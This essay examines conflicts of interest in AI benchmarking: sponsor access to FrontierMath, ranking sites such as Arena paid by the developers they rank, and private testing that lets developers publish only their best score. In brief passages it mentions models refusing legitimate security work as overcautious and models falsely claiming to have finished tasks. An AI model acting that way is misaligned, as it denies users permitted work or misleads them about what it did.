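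Other companies' scores soon made that access look less important. The scores below are for the original set of problems, now called Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI published the two from October 2025 in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) and the last in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

| Date | Model | Developer | Who ran the test | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
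| December 2024 | o3, early version | OpenAI | OpenAI | 180 | 25.2% |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | OpenAI | Epoch AI | 290 | About 10% |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, with web search | OpenAI | OpenAI, with Epoch AI grading | 290 | 27% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Epoch AI | 290 | 29% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Epoch AI | 290 | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Epoch AI | 285, after corrections | 87% |

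By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Google and Anthropic got high scores without the access OpenAI had, so a model doesn't need that access to do well. But this doesn't show whether the access helped OpenAI in 2024.

The rise from 2025 to 2026 also reflects repairs to the test. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Secrecy probably helped the errors go unnoticed, because few outsiders could check the problems.

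OpenAI was also involved in the repairs. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists paid work as well as grants, includes a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026. A sponsor that helps correct an answer key could push for corrections that suit its own models. The results show no sign of this. Scores rose for all models, their order stayed similar, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

The old errors could help show whether a model was trained on the original solutions. A model that had memorised them would sometimes repeat the wrong answers, while one that worked the problems out itself would rarely reach the same wrong integer by chance. Epoch AI has regraded old answers before, so it could look for such matches in past runs. The check would need some care, because a "wrong" answer can follow correctly from the wording of a faulty question.

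Google DeepMind has joined OpenAI as a large client of Epoch AI. Epoch's work for DeepMind includes model evaluations in 2025 and a 2026 test of DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, came out in July 2026 on different terms. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and each comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns the benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to anyone, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. A buyer can privately test as many attempts as it likes, which could still help it choose among versions of a model. But there are no known solutions to leak, and a mathematician must confirm each solution before Epoch AI adds it to the headline count. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath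 Erdős* describes a similar benchmark of 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026.

### Whether a developer has to pay

Epoch AI's defence of sponsorship is that good benchmarks need a lot of money. One outsider, working from its job advertisements, put the cost of FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million. The mathematician Jason Rute made a broader defence in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). Rute called the lack of disclosure a huge mistake but thought the critics too harsh, because older mathematics benchmarks were public, so that any company could train on them, and many contained errors. A test that one company can see may well be better than a test that every company can see. (The 2026 audit has since weakened the point about errors.)

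The claim that few others would pay is harder to accept. Someone in the same discussion mentioned a $9 million fund from the trading firm XTX for benchmarks of this kind. Epoch AI had also received a $4.1 million general support grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in April 2024, although it had other projects to pay for. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, later supported the pilot of Open Problems. But developers still supply much of the money. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics, committed $15 million in money and resources to have mathematicians evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

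Epoch AI's need for money wouldn't explain why OpenAI had to own the problems, see the answers or keep its name secret, even if OpenAI had been the only willing funder. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published the model's score of 2% on Tier 4. A sponsor might pay less for a benchmark without special access, and Epoch AI may have had little bargaining power in 2024, but Besiroglu said that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open.

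An operator that keeps control of its test can also check a developer's claims on launch day. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, several figures in its post changed within hours, including one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 that fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose to 83%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI called such changes normal checking. Readers could compare the ARC-AGI-3 score with the 99.9% that ARC Prize found in its own test, albeit with a particularly powerful setup. Nobody had a comparable figure for o3 on FrontierMath in December 2024.

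Mathematicians have also tried using new problems for each test. In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each to solve ten research problems. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Developers had some involvement, since Anthropic supplied the software for one of the systems, but the organisers published the problems, solutions, referees' reports and costs within two weeks of the test. New problems need to stay secret only until the test is over, so there is much less privileged access for a sponsor to buy. However, ten problems are too few for a precise comparison. GPT-6 Astra solved seven and a more elaborate system built on it solved nine, a difference that can't be reliably distinguished from luck.

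## Ranking sites whose customers are the companies they rank

OpenAI paid for a single benchmark, but some ranking sites sell services to developers all year round and can lose regular income if a developer is unhappy. They need the money because testing is expensive and readers usually get the rankings free. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article about what Artificial Analysis spends on tests, reports that the cost of testing reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) was becoming hard for startups and academic labs to afford. The article covers only the cost of the tests, and a site must also pay its staff.

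| Source of income | Who provides it | What it could tempt a site to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and donations | Foundations, universities, technology companies | Avoid offending a donor who might give again |
| Investment | Venture capital funds | Chase large customers, or go easy on other companies the funds own |
| Private evaluations | Developers | Choose tests, categories and publication dates that suit good customers |
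| Subscriptions and advice | Companies deciding which model to buy | Change the rankings often enough to make the advice seem necessary |
| Routing fees | Users whose requests the site passes on to a model | Recommend the models that earn it the most |
| Donated tests and expertise | Companies active in the field | Measure what those companies' products do well |

Routing, the newest of these, is a service that picks a model for each request. Arena has built a router called Max, according to *Arena owns model feedback loop*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra. Its competitor OpenRouter keeps 5% of what users spend on models. At that rate, a router earns 50 cents when it sends a task to a model that charges $10, and 10 cents when it picks one that charges $2. A company that both ranked and routed on those terms would earn five times as much by recommending the more expensive model.

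### How Arena became a business

Companies that make models were already among Arena's backers when it was an academic project. LMSYS, the nonprofit that incubated Chatbot Arena, lists NVIDIA, Google Cloud and Google's Kaggle among its donors. The list covers all of the nonprofit's projects, and some donors may have joined after Arena left. Donors can give computing equipment as well as cash.

The researchers formed a company in April 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they had no investors then and had not decided how the company would make money. The following month it raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025). On 16 September the company, then called LMArena, launched its first commercial product, AI Evaluations.

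Arena's annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Annualized revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so the June figure implies monthly sales of about $8.3 million. Felicis, one of Arena's main investors, wrote that the company was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. That figure was presumably annualized too, because a product launched in mid-September and selling at a rate of $30 million a year would have brought in less than $9 million by the end of the year.

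Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue doesn't recur automatically as a subscription would. A large customer can cut its spending without waiting for a contract to expire.

Investors nevertheless expect much more growth. Arena raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation in January 2026 and another $200 million at $3.1 billion in October, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported. The October valuation is about 31 times Arena's annualized revenue in June.

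### What developers buy from Arena

When LMArena launched AI Evaluations, it said developers who bought the service would get a detailed analysis of how users judged their models, samples of the underlying feedback, and an agreed delivery date. Developers can also get research datasets, for instance to study how people talk models out of their safety rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Some testing takes place before a model's release, under a code name.

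Users can chat, vote and read Arena's leaderboard for free. Arena has promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It has also promised flexible prices for nonprofits and makers of open-weight models. Its founders say no company can pay for a place on the public leaderboard or for removal from it.

A paying developer could still rise in the rankings without any favour from Arena. If it learns from the paid service that users dislike its model's long answers, it can train the next version to write shorter ones, and the votes for that version will be genuine. A developer that can't afford the service has to guess what Arena's voters prefer.

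### Customers and shareholders

The evidence shows only that the developers Arena ranks are its customers, although several accounts say they have also invested in it. The Information reported in January 2026 that Arena evaluated models for customers including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. None of the four appears in Arena's published lists of investors.

The mistake may have begun with TechCrunch's March 2026 podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*. Its description calls the ranked companies Arena's "backers" and mentions "taking money from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic". The second phrase could describe customers' payments. But an online summary with the same title (2026) lists OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as backers of Arena's funding rounds, and BitcoinWorld's *AI Model Leaderboard Arena* describes a "strategic investment" by OpenAI, Google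 and Anthropic.

LMArena named eight investors in its January round: Felicis, UC Investments (which manages the University of California's money), Andreessen Horowitz, The House Fund, LDVP, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Laude Ventures. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, whose other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital. Salesforce Ventures is the closest to a developer on either list, since its parent company has released some models. Funding announcements can leave out small shareholders, so another developer could still own a share.

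Arena's investors also own parts of companies it ranks. Anthropic named Salesforce Ventures as an investor in 2023 and said Lightspeed led its $3.5 billion round in March 2025. Andreessen Horowitz invested in xAI in 2024, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI. Arena's chairman, Ion Stoica, also co-founded the data company Databricks, which released the open-weight model DBRX in 2024.

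An investor's stake in a developer can be worth far more than its stake in Arena. Suppose a fund owns 5% of Arena, worth $155 million, and 1% of a developer worth $500 billion. If a good ranking raised the developer's value by 1%, the fund would gain $50 million, about a third of the value of its Arena stake. But funds don't set the rankings, and Arena's investors would want different developers to win. They are more likely to share an interest in low rankings for developers that none of them has invested in, such as a university group.

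### Artificial Analysis and its partners

Artificial Analysis describes itself as "the independent benchmarking company for AI". It has two main groups of customers, according to Summify's summary of an interview with its founders. Businesses subscribe to its data and reports to help them decide which AI to use, and AI companies pay for private benchmarking. The public website is free.

Subscribers give Artificial Analysis a reason to be accurate, because a business that wastes money on a poor model after following its advice may cancel. Its private benchmarking for developers creates the same conflict of interest as Arena's evaluations. The conflict is more serious if developers supply a larger share of its income than subscribers do. If developers supplied 90%, for example, Artificial Analysis would have to be careful not to offend the largest of them.

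Several backers of Artificial Analysis have ties to companies it tests. Nat Friedman, who also paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Daniel Gross both joined Meta in 2025. Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and makes a few itself. Artificial Analysis names these people on its website but doesn't give the size of their stakes.

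Artificial Analysis (2026) formed a different kind of tie when it launched its Cyber Index on 25 September 2026. The index ranks models by how well they find and fix security flaws in software. A group of companies called the Cyber Index Alliance helps design it by giving "expert input on scope and methodology". The group's first members were NVIDIA, IBM, Vercel and Collinear AI. NVIDIA makes the Nemotron models, and IBM makes the Granite models.

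Decisions about a benchmark's scope can change which model ranks first. The Cyber Index gives models access to a program's source code and never requires them to build a working attack. It also reports "safety blocks" separately from successes. A cautious model may refuse legitimate security work because it resembles hacking, and a rule that counted every refusal as a failure would lower that model's rank. A developer advising on such a rule would know which version favored its own models.

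Nothing suggests that NVIDIA or IBM pressed for such a rule, and their engineers probably know things about security that a benchmarking company doesn't. Artificial Analysis could remove most of the doubt by publishing what each partner recommended and which recommendations it accepted.

Of the other two partners, Collinear AI contributed CWE-Bench, a test with 120 tasks, and Vercel contributed DeepsecBench. A research centre at Berkeley developed the third test in the index. Both companies' tests are private, so businesses with their own commercial interests hold two of the three tests. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, also backs Artificial Analysis. If Vercel trained a model to find security flaws, it would already have the answers to one of the tests. Artificial Analysis calls the result an "independent, like-for-like comparison". That may fairly describe how it runs the tests,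 but it didn't design them independently of the industry.

### Design Arena

The same business model has spread to newer sites. Design Arena, where people vote on websites and other designs that models produce, opened in July 2025 with eight models and around 3,000 users. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the site had annualized revenue of $60 million a year later. Most of the growth came from leading AI developers, which pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences, diagnostic reports and benchmarking timed for a model's launch.

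According to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*, the site pairs models at random, hides their names, publishes their configurations and marks scores based on few votes as preliminary. Sacra concludes that these safeguards help but don't remove the conflict of interest. As at Arena, they do little to protect the operator's other decisions from that conflict, such as which categories to create. Sacra contrasts the site with Vals AI, an evaluation company that promotes its independence to customers.

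### The reputation argument

Ranking companies have an obvious reply to all this, which is that nobody would pay for a ranking they didn't trust. When it became a company, LMArena wrote that staying neutral "will always be essential to the success of our business". In an interview reported in TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), Angelopoulos presented independence from the developers as central to its position in the market. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

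1. If a site sold ranks, outsiders would find out.
2. Discovery would destroy the site's business.
3. A site that wants to survive will therefore stay neutral.

The claim that favouritism would be detected is convincing for large favours. If Arena moved a mediocre model into first place, millions of users could notice, and the model would do worse on other leaderboards. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. Changing scores in secret would require help from employees, any of whom could reveal it.

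A small favour is much harder to detect. The two leading Gemini models were seven points apart in November, which means the higher-rated one would be expected to win 51% of contests between them instead of 50%. If Arena secretly gave a customer those seven points, an outsider who ran a separate blind vote between the two models would need about 19,000 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Even then, Arena could reasonably say that the outsider's voters had different tastes or asked different questions.

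An operator can also help a customer by changing the scoring rules in a defensible way, without altering any score directly. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the "steerability" score on its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks). The old score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes got no credit, so Arena began to assess every turn it could judge. Arena said that the newest leading models need fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage.

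The new rule measures something users care about, and Arena explained it in public. It also favours the newest models from leading developers, some of which are Arena's customers. Outsiders can check the reasoning, but they can't tell whether Arena would have fixed the problem as promptly if the old score had benefited those developers. A site could favour its customers for years through sensible decisions like this one if it were quicker to notice the problems that hurt those customers.

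Outsiders have uncovered unequal treatment before, but it took effort and inside knowledge. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Singh and colleagues say they asked Arena's organisers in November 2024 about differences in how often models appeared. During those discussions, they learned that some developers were testing several versions privately. They published their paper about five months later. Most of them worked at Cohere, and an ordinary reader would have had much less information.

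The same episode is the best available test of whether discovery destroys a ranking site's business. Investors and customers didn't abandon Arena over a serious public charge of unfairness. About three weeks after Singh and colleagues published their criticisms, Arena announced its $100 million of seed funding, and within fourteen months it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. But Arena disputed the paper, and nobody had accused it of selling ranks, so a worse scandal might have done more damage.

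They also had few alternatives. Yupp, another site where users compared models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. The Next Web concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left. That overlooks Design Arena but is nearly true for general chatbots. An established evaluator can also survive serious accusations about its ratings. In 2015 the credit-rating agency S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states over its ratings of mortgage securities, and it is still one of the largest agencies.

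A developer wants an accurate private report to help it improve its models and a flattering public rank to use in advertisements, and a site could supply both. Developers as a group need the public to believe the leaderboard, because a high rank would otherwise be worthless as advertising, but each of them would still benefit from a small exception in its own favour.

### The leverage of a large customer

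According to Sacra, a few large customers supply most of Design Arena's revenue. If one customer supplied 15% of Arena's revenue, losing it permanently could reduce Arena's value by a similar share, or about $465 million at the October valuation. Suppose that customer would certainly leave unless Arena did it a favour, and that discovery of the favour would make Arena worthless. An operator that cared only about money would then grant the favour if it thought the chance of discovery was below 15%. If discovery would only halve Arena's value, the threshold would be 30%.

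Most threats to leave are less credible than that. If the chance of the customer leaving were only one in ten, the two thresholds would fall to 1.5% and 3%. The reputation argument is therefore strong when the favour is blatant and the customer is probably bluffing, but weak when the favour is hard to detect and the customer is large and serious about leaving.

Arena has some leverage of its own. Developers cite its rankings when they launch models, and they can't avoid being ranked if they stop paying, because Arena promises to rank public models whether or not their makers are customers. But developers can spend the money elsewhere. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback for training models.

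### Incentives and evidence of favouritism

The incentives are well documented. Developers pay Arena, Artificial Analysis and Design Arena. Some of Arena's investors have also invested in the companies it ranks, and two model developers advise on the Cyber Index. There appears to be no published evidence that any developer bought a better rank from any of these sites.

The unequal treatment Singh and colleagues reported can't be a result of AI Evaluations, because Arena launched the product about five months after their paper. Donations don't explain it well either, since Google and OpenAI benefited most from the uneven sampling and, of those two, only Google is on LMSYS' list of donors. Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more. If that is right, a site can end up giving large developers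 an advantage without being paid to.

A customer's high ranking does not by itself show sponsor bias. Alongside its October funding, Arena released a ranking of how well models stick to what users want, for instance by not falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). OpenAI is a customer, but Anthropic seems to pay Arena too, and in March its Claude models led Arena's rankings for expert users in law, medicine and business.

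Researchers could look for favouritism as Jiang and colleagues did with bond ratings. They would compare each developer's position on Arena with its position on other sites, before and after it became a customer. A rise on Arena alone would be suspicious, though the developer might only have used the feedback it bought to tune its models to suit Arena's voters.

Changes to the rules would give a cleaner test for bias toward customers, because a developer's improvement can't explain them. Arena has logged every change to its methods since July 2025. Researchers could apply the rules from before and after each change to the same votes, then count how often the change helped customers relative to everyone else. If the changes were neutral and unrelated to one another, about half would help customers, and the chance of at least 15 out of 20 doing so would be about 2%. The researchers would need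 enough data to recalculate the scores and would have to know who was paying Arena at the time.

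## Private testing and publishing only the best score

In private testing, Arena shows an unreleased model to voters under an anonymous label and gives the score only to the developer. By late May 2025, Arena had run more than 300 of these tests and evaluated more than 400 public models. Private testing helps a company find out how much voters like a model, but it also lets a company test twenty models and release only the one with the highest score.

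### Counting the private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025, revised May 2025) made the scale of the practice widely known. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere. A ninth, Noah Smith, was at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit whose models Arena also ranked. The other four were at Princeton, Stanford, MIT and the University of Waterloo.

The study covers 243 models from 42 developers and draws on about 2 million of Arena's head-to-head comparisons, most of which Arena had made public. Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers had to look for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, they ran a program that started 5,864 comparisons and prompted the anonymous models for their identities. Arena discards a vote when a model's response reveals its identity, and as a further precaution the program voted only for ties.

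On the main leaderboard, the program found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. A smaller search of the leaderboard for models that interpret images found another 16 from Meta, bringing the company's total to 43. It found none from academic labs. Another 14 anonymous models never gave a usable answer.

Asking a model who made it is an imperfect method. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass questions on to other companies' models, mostly answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 models counted as Meta's, labelled "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", gave only 18 answers between them. Another company's model built on Meta's Llama might have answered in the same way. Excluding those seven would still leave Meta with 20. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its written reply.

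The count may also be too low. The program found six private models from Cohere, while Arena's records showed nine over a slightly longer period. Meta was about to launch Llama 4 during those months, so its large lead over other developers in the number of private models may have been temporary.

Singh and colleagues suspected that the practice was older. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini version retook first place a day later. A company can't build a new model in a day, so Google had probably been testing more than one version, though the dates don't show how many it tried and discarded.

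### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and one of its models, Llama 4 Maverick, entered Arena in second place. People who downloaded the public version were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Arena had ranked a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons so that people could see what voters had liked. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

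Maverick's original score may have been accurate for the model that voters saw, but it misled readers, who took it to describe the model they could download. That could have happened even if Meta had tested only one model. Picking the best of many scores is a separate problem, which can arise even when the developer releases the model it tested. Meta may also have done this, since Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants before one model appeared publicly in second place. But neither company has published the other variants' scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta chose the experimental version because it had scored highest.

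### How picking the best score inflates it

The best of several Arena scores is partly due to luck, as it would be if versions of a model were compared on FrontierMath. On Arena, the luck comes from different voters asking different questions. Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model and each gets about 1,200 votes, which gives its score a standard error of roughly 10 points. The copy with the highest score leads the others only by chance.

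The expected error in the best score is

excess = c(N) × standard error

where N is the number of copies and c(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Identical copies tested | c(N) | Expected excess, with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
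| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

Going from one copy to ten adds 15 points, but going from ten to fifty adds only 7 more. A 15-point gain can matter, because only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena in November 2026.

The luck fades if voting continues after the developer has made its choice. New voters don't know that the model won a private contest, so their votes are as likely to lower its score as to raise it. If Arena pools the old and new votes,

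remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

With ten copies and 1,200 votes each, the winner's score starts about 15.4 points too high. The excess falls to 7.7 points once the winner has 2,400 votes in total, and to 1.5 points at 12,000. If Arena counted only new votes, the excess would disappear at once, but the score would be less precise until enough of them came in.

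Developers usually test variants that differ in their training, so some are better than others. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, again with a standard error of 10 points for each measurement. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 points, and the best of ten will score about 34 points above the average variant. Real differences account for 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80%, of the variance. On average, then, about 27 of the 34 points are real and 7 are luck, so the best variant's score will fall by about 7 points when it is measured again with new votes.

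This can be unfair to developers that test fewer variants. Suppose a rival's variants are 15 points better on average, but it submits only one because it doesn't know it can test more. The first developer's chosen model will still be about 12 points better than the rival's, even with all the luck removed. Arena would be ranking the two released models correctly, but the ranking would be a poor guide to which company generally builds better models, because the rival would have led by 15 points if it had also tested ten. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the weaker family of models came out ahead because only its developer had several tries.

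Choosing the variant with the best score also selects only for the qualities that voters reward. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that Arena's voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A developer with twenty variants could end up choosing the one whose formatting voters like best, even if another was more accurate. Collecting more votes would not correct this, because voters would still prefer that formatting.

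### Two live experiments

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves, using Cohere's Aya Vision models. They submitted the two identical copies of a small model whose scores differed by 17 points, and two different versions of a larger one. Both versions had been serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better on some benchmarks than on others.

| Models tested | Scores, with 95% intervals | Gap | Chance of a gap this large between equal models | Models ranked in between |
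|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1,052 ± 22 and 1,069 ± 21 | 17 | About 27% | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1,059 ± 21 and 1,097 ± 27 | 38 | About 3% | 9 |

The chances in the table follow from the intervals. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of a score, so the score of each copy of the small model had a standard error of about 11 points. Because both scores can be wrong, the gap between two copies has a standard error of about 15 points, which makes a gap of 17 points unremarkable.

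Arena made the same point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, though it gave slightly different figures (1,054 and 1,069). The two intervals overlap, so the difference was within the uncertainty Arena reports. Arena also complained that the study's original version left out the intervals, which the revised version includes.

Arena can fairly cite this result as evidence that its intervals were accurate, since identical models received statistically indistinguishable scores. But the result also supports Singh and colleagues' argument, because a developer allowed to keep only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model.

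The gap between the larger models is harder to put down to chance, which suggests that voters did prefer one version. But this is only one pair, and Singh and colleagues describe the scores as "the extreme ends" of those the two models obtained, so the gap may look larger than is typical. If the difference was real, the experiment showed that a developer can use Arena to find its more popular model. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that counts as gaming the leaderboard.

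### Learning from voters' questions

Private testing also gives a developer data. A developer that serves its model through its own API can record every prompt Arena sends to it. A group whose model runs on another company's service has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample, which at the time meant 20% of the data involving its own models. More variants bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the proportion of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

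Singh and colleagues counted the comparisons involving each developer's models to estimate how much data the developer had received. OpenAI had 20.4% of the total and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%, and another 41 that the study classed as fully open-source had 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had a combined 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Arena's choices about which models to show and keep contributed to these differences, as did the number of models each developer submitted.

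The data might help a developer prepare for questions that voters will ask again. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-duplicates. With so few questions recurring, memorising old ones would have limited value. A developer could gain more by using the data to learn what kinds of questions Arena's users ask and what kinds of answers they prefer.

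To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained the first only on Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual material. For the second and third, they replaced 30% and 70% of that mixture with Arena data and kept the rest of the training the same. They then gave the models 500 English questions from ArenaHard, a test that Arena's team had built from its users' harder questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the winner.

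| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, a relative gain of 112%. Chance can't explain a rise that large over 500 questions. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the benefit was specific to Arena.

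The experiment shows that Arena data helps a small model on questions like Arena's, but it is weaker evidence about the leaderboard. LMArena reasonably objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test marked by a language model, with no human votes. A rise from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be worth about 200 points on Arena, and the study doesn't show that real voters would have rewarded the third model by nearly that much. ArenaHard's rankings usually agree closely with Arena's, but the agreement could weaken once a developer trains specifically for such questions.

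The claim that the gain was specific to Arena is also uncertain. MMLU tests factual knowledge, and a model can become much better at conversation without knowing more facts. The model with 30% Arena data had the lowest MMLU score, so scores didn't fall steadily as the share of Arena data rose. A fairer comparison would have replaced the same share of the mixture with good conversations from another source. If those had helped as much, the benefit would have come from conversational data in general.

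On the other hand, the researchers had less Arena data than the largest developers, who they believe could have had five to ten times as much. The researchers also did not try to find the best data mixture. No public evidence shows how much Arena data the largest developers used in training.

### Arena's reply

The largest dispute over numbers was about how much private testing could raise a score. The first version of the paper put the gain at about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, objected that this came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed, and that the simulation didn't use Arena's rating method. The authors reran the simulation with the Bradley-Terry model, and the revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 different variants. The new figure still depends on an assumed spread between variants, because outsiders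 have no data on how much developers' private models differ.

The two sides' estimates are much closer for identical models. LMArena estimated that testing 50 of them with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by about 11 points. Singh and colleagues estimated 17.7 points, but their formula is an approximation that runs high. Multiplying their standard error of 6.34 points by the c(N) for 50 copies gives 14.3 points, about 3 more than LMArena's figure.

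Arena counts only luck as bias, while Singh and colleagues also count the real differences between variants. Arena wrote in its note that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". In a statement reported by The Decoder, its team said that if private tests help developers match the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". These arguments reasonably defend the score as a description of one released model. They don't address the complaint that some developers got more chances than others, or that a variant can appeal to Arena's voters without being better for other users.

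Arena also said that the effect of luck soon disappears as it collects more votes, which is right for an established model. By 22 November 2026, the average model on the main leaderboard had taken part in about 43,000 votes. If 3,000 of them came from a private test that had inflated the score by 11 points, less than one point of the excess would remain. But developers advertise their rank on launch day, when most or all of the votes may come from the private test. The excess can also be larger then. Arena now requires only 1,000 votes, and because the effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, its own estimate of 11 points would rise to about 19.

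Its other replies concerned access and openness:

- **Equal treatment.** To support its claim that private testing was open to every developer, Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere with nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of Cohere's tests were experiments for the study, however. They show that a company that knew about private testing could get it, not that every developer knew.
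- **A secret policy.** Arena had published its rules on unreleased models on 1 March 2024. It also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this out.
- **The share of open models.** The first version of the paper gave open-source models 8.8% of the data. Arena put the figure for all open models at 40.9%. The difference is mostly one of definition, and the revised paper's two categories add up to 38.6%.

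In its first public response, Arena said it had designed its policy to stop developers from reporting only their highest score, by publishing a score only for the model they release. Willison was disappointed by this answer. If a developer uses the private scores to choose which model to release, publishing only that model's score hides the others.

### Arena's current rules

Companies have continued to test models privately. According to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 under the codename "summit", and Google tested an image model as "Nano Banana". Arena has been open about one purpose of these tests, telling its users that codenames help companies "learn about what to release publicly".

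Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the policy Arena had in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Only the developer receives an unreleased model's score, and it can withdraw the model during the test | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
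| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models and sets no shares by type | No |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments | In part |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of retired models | Yes |

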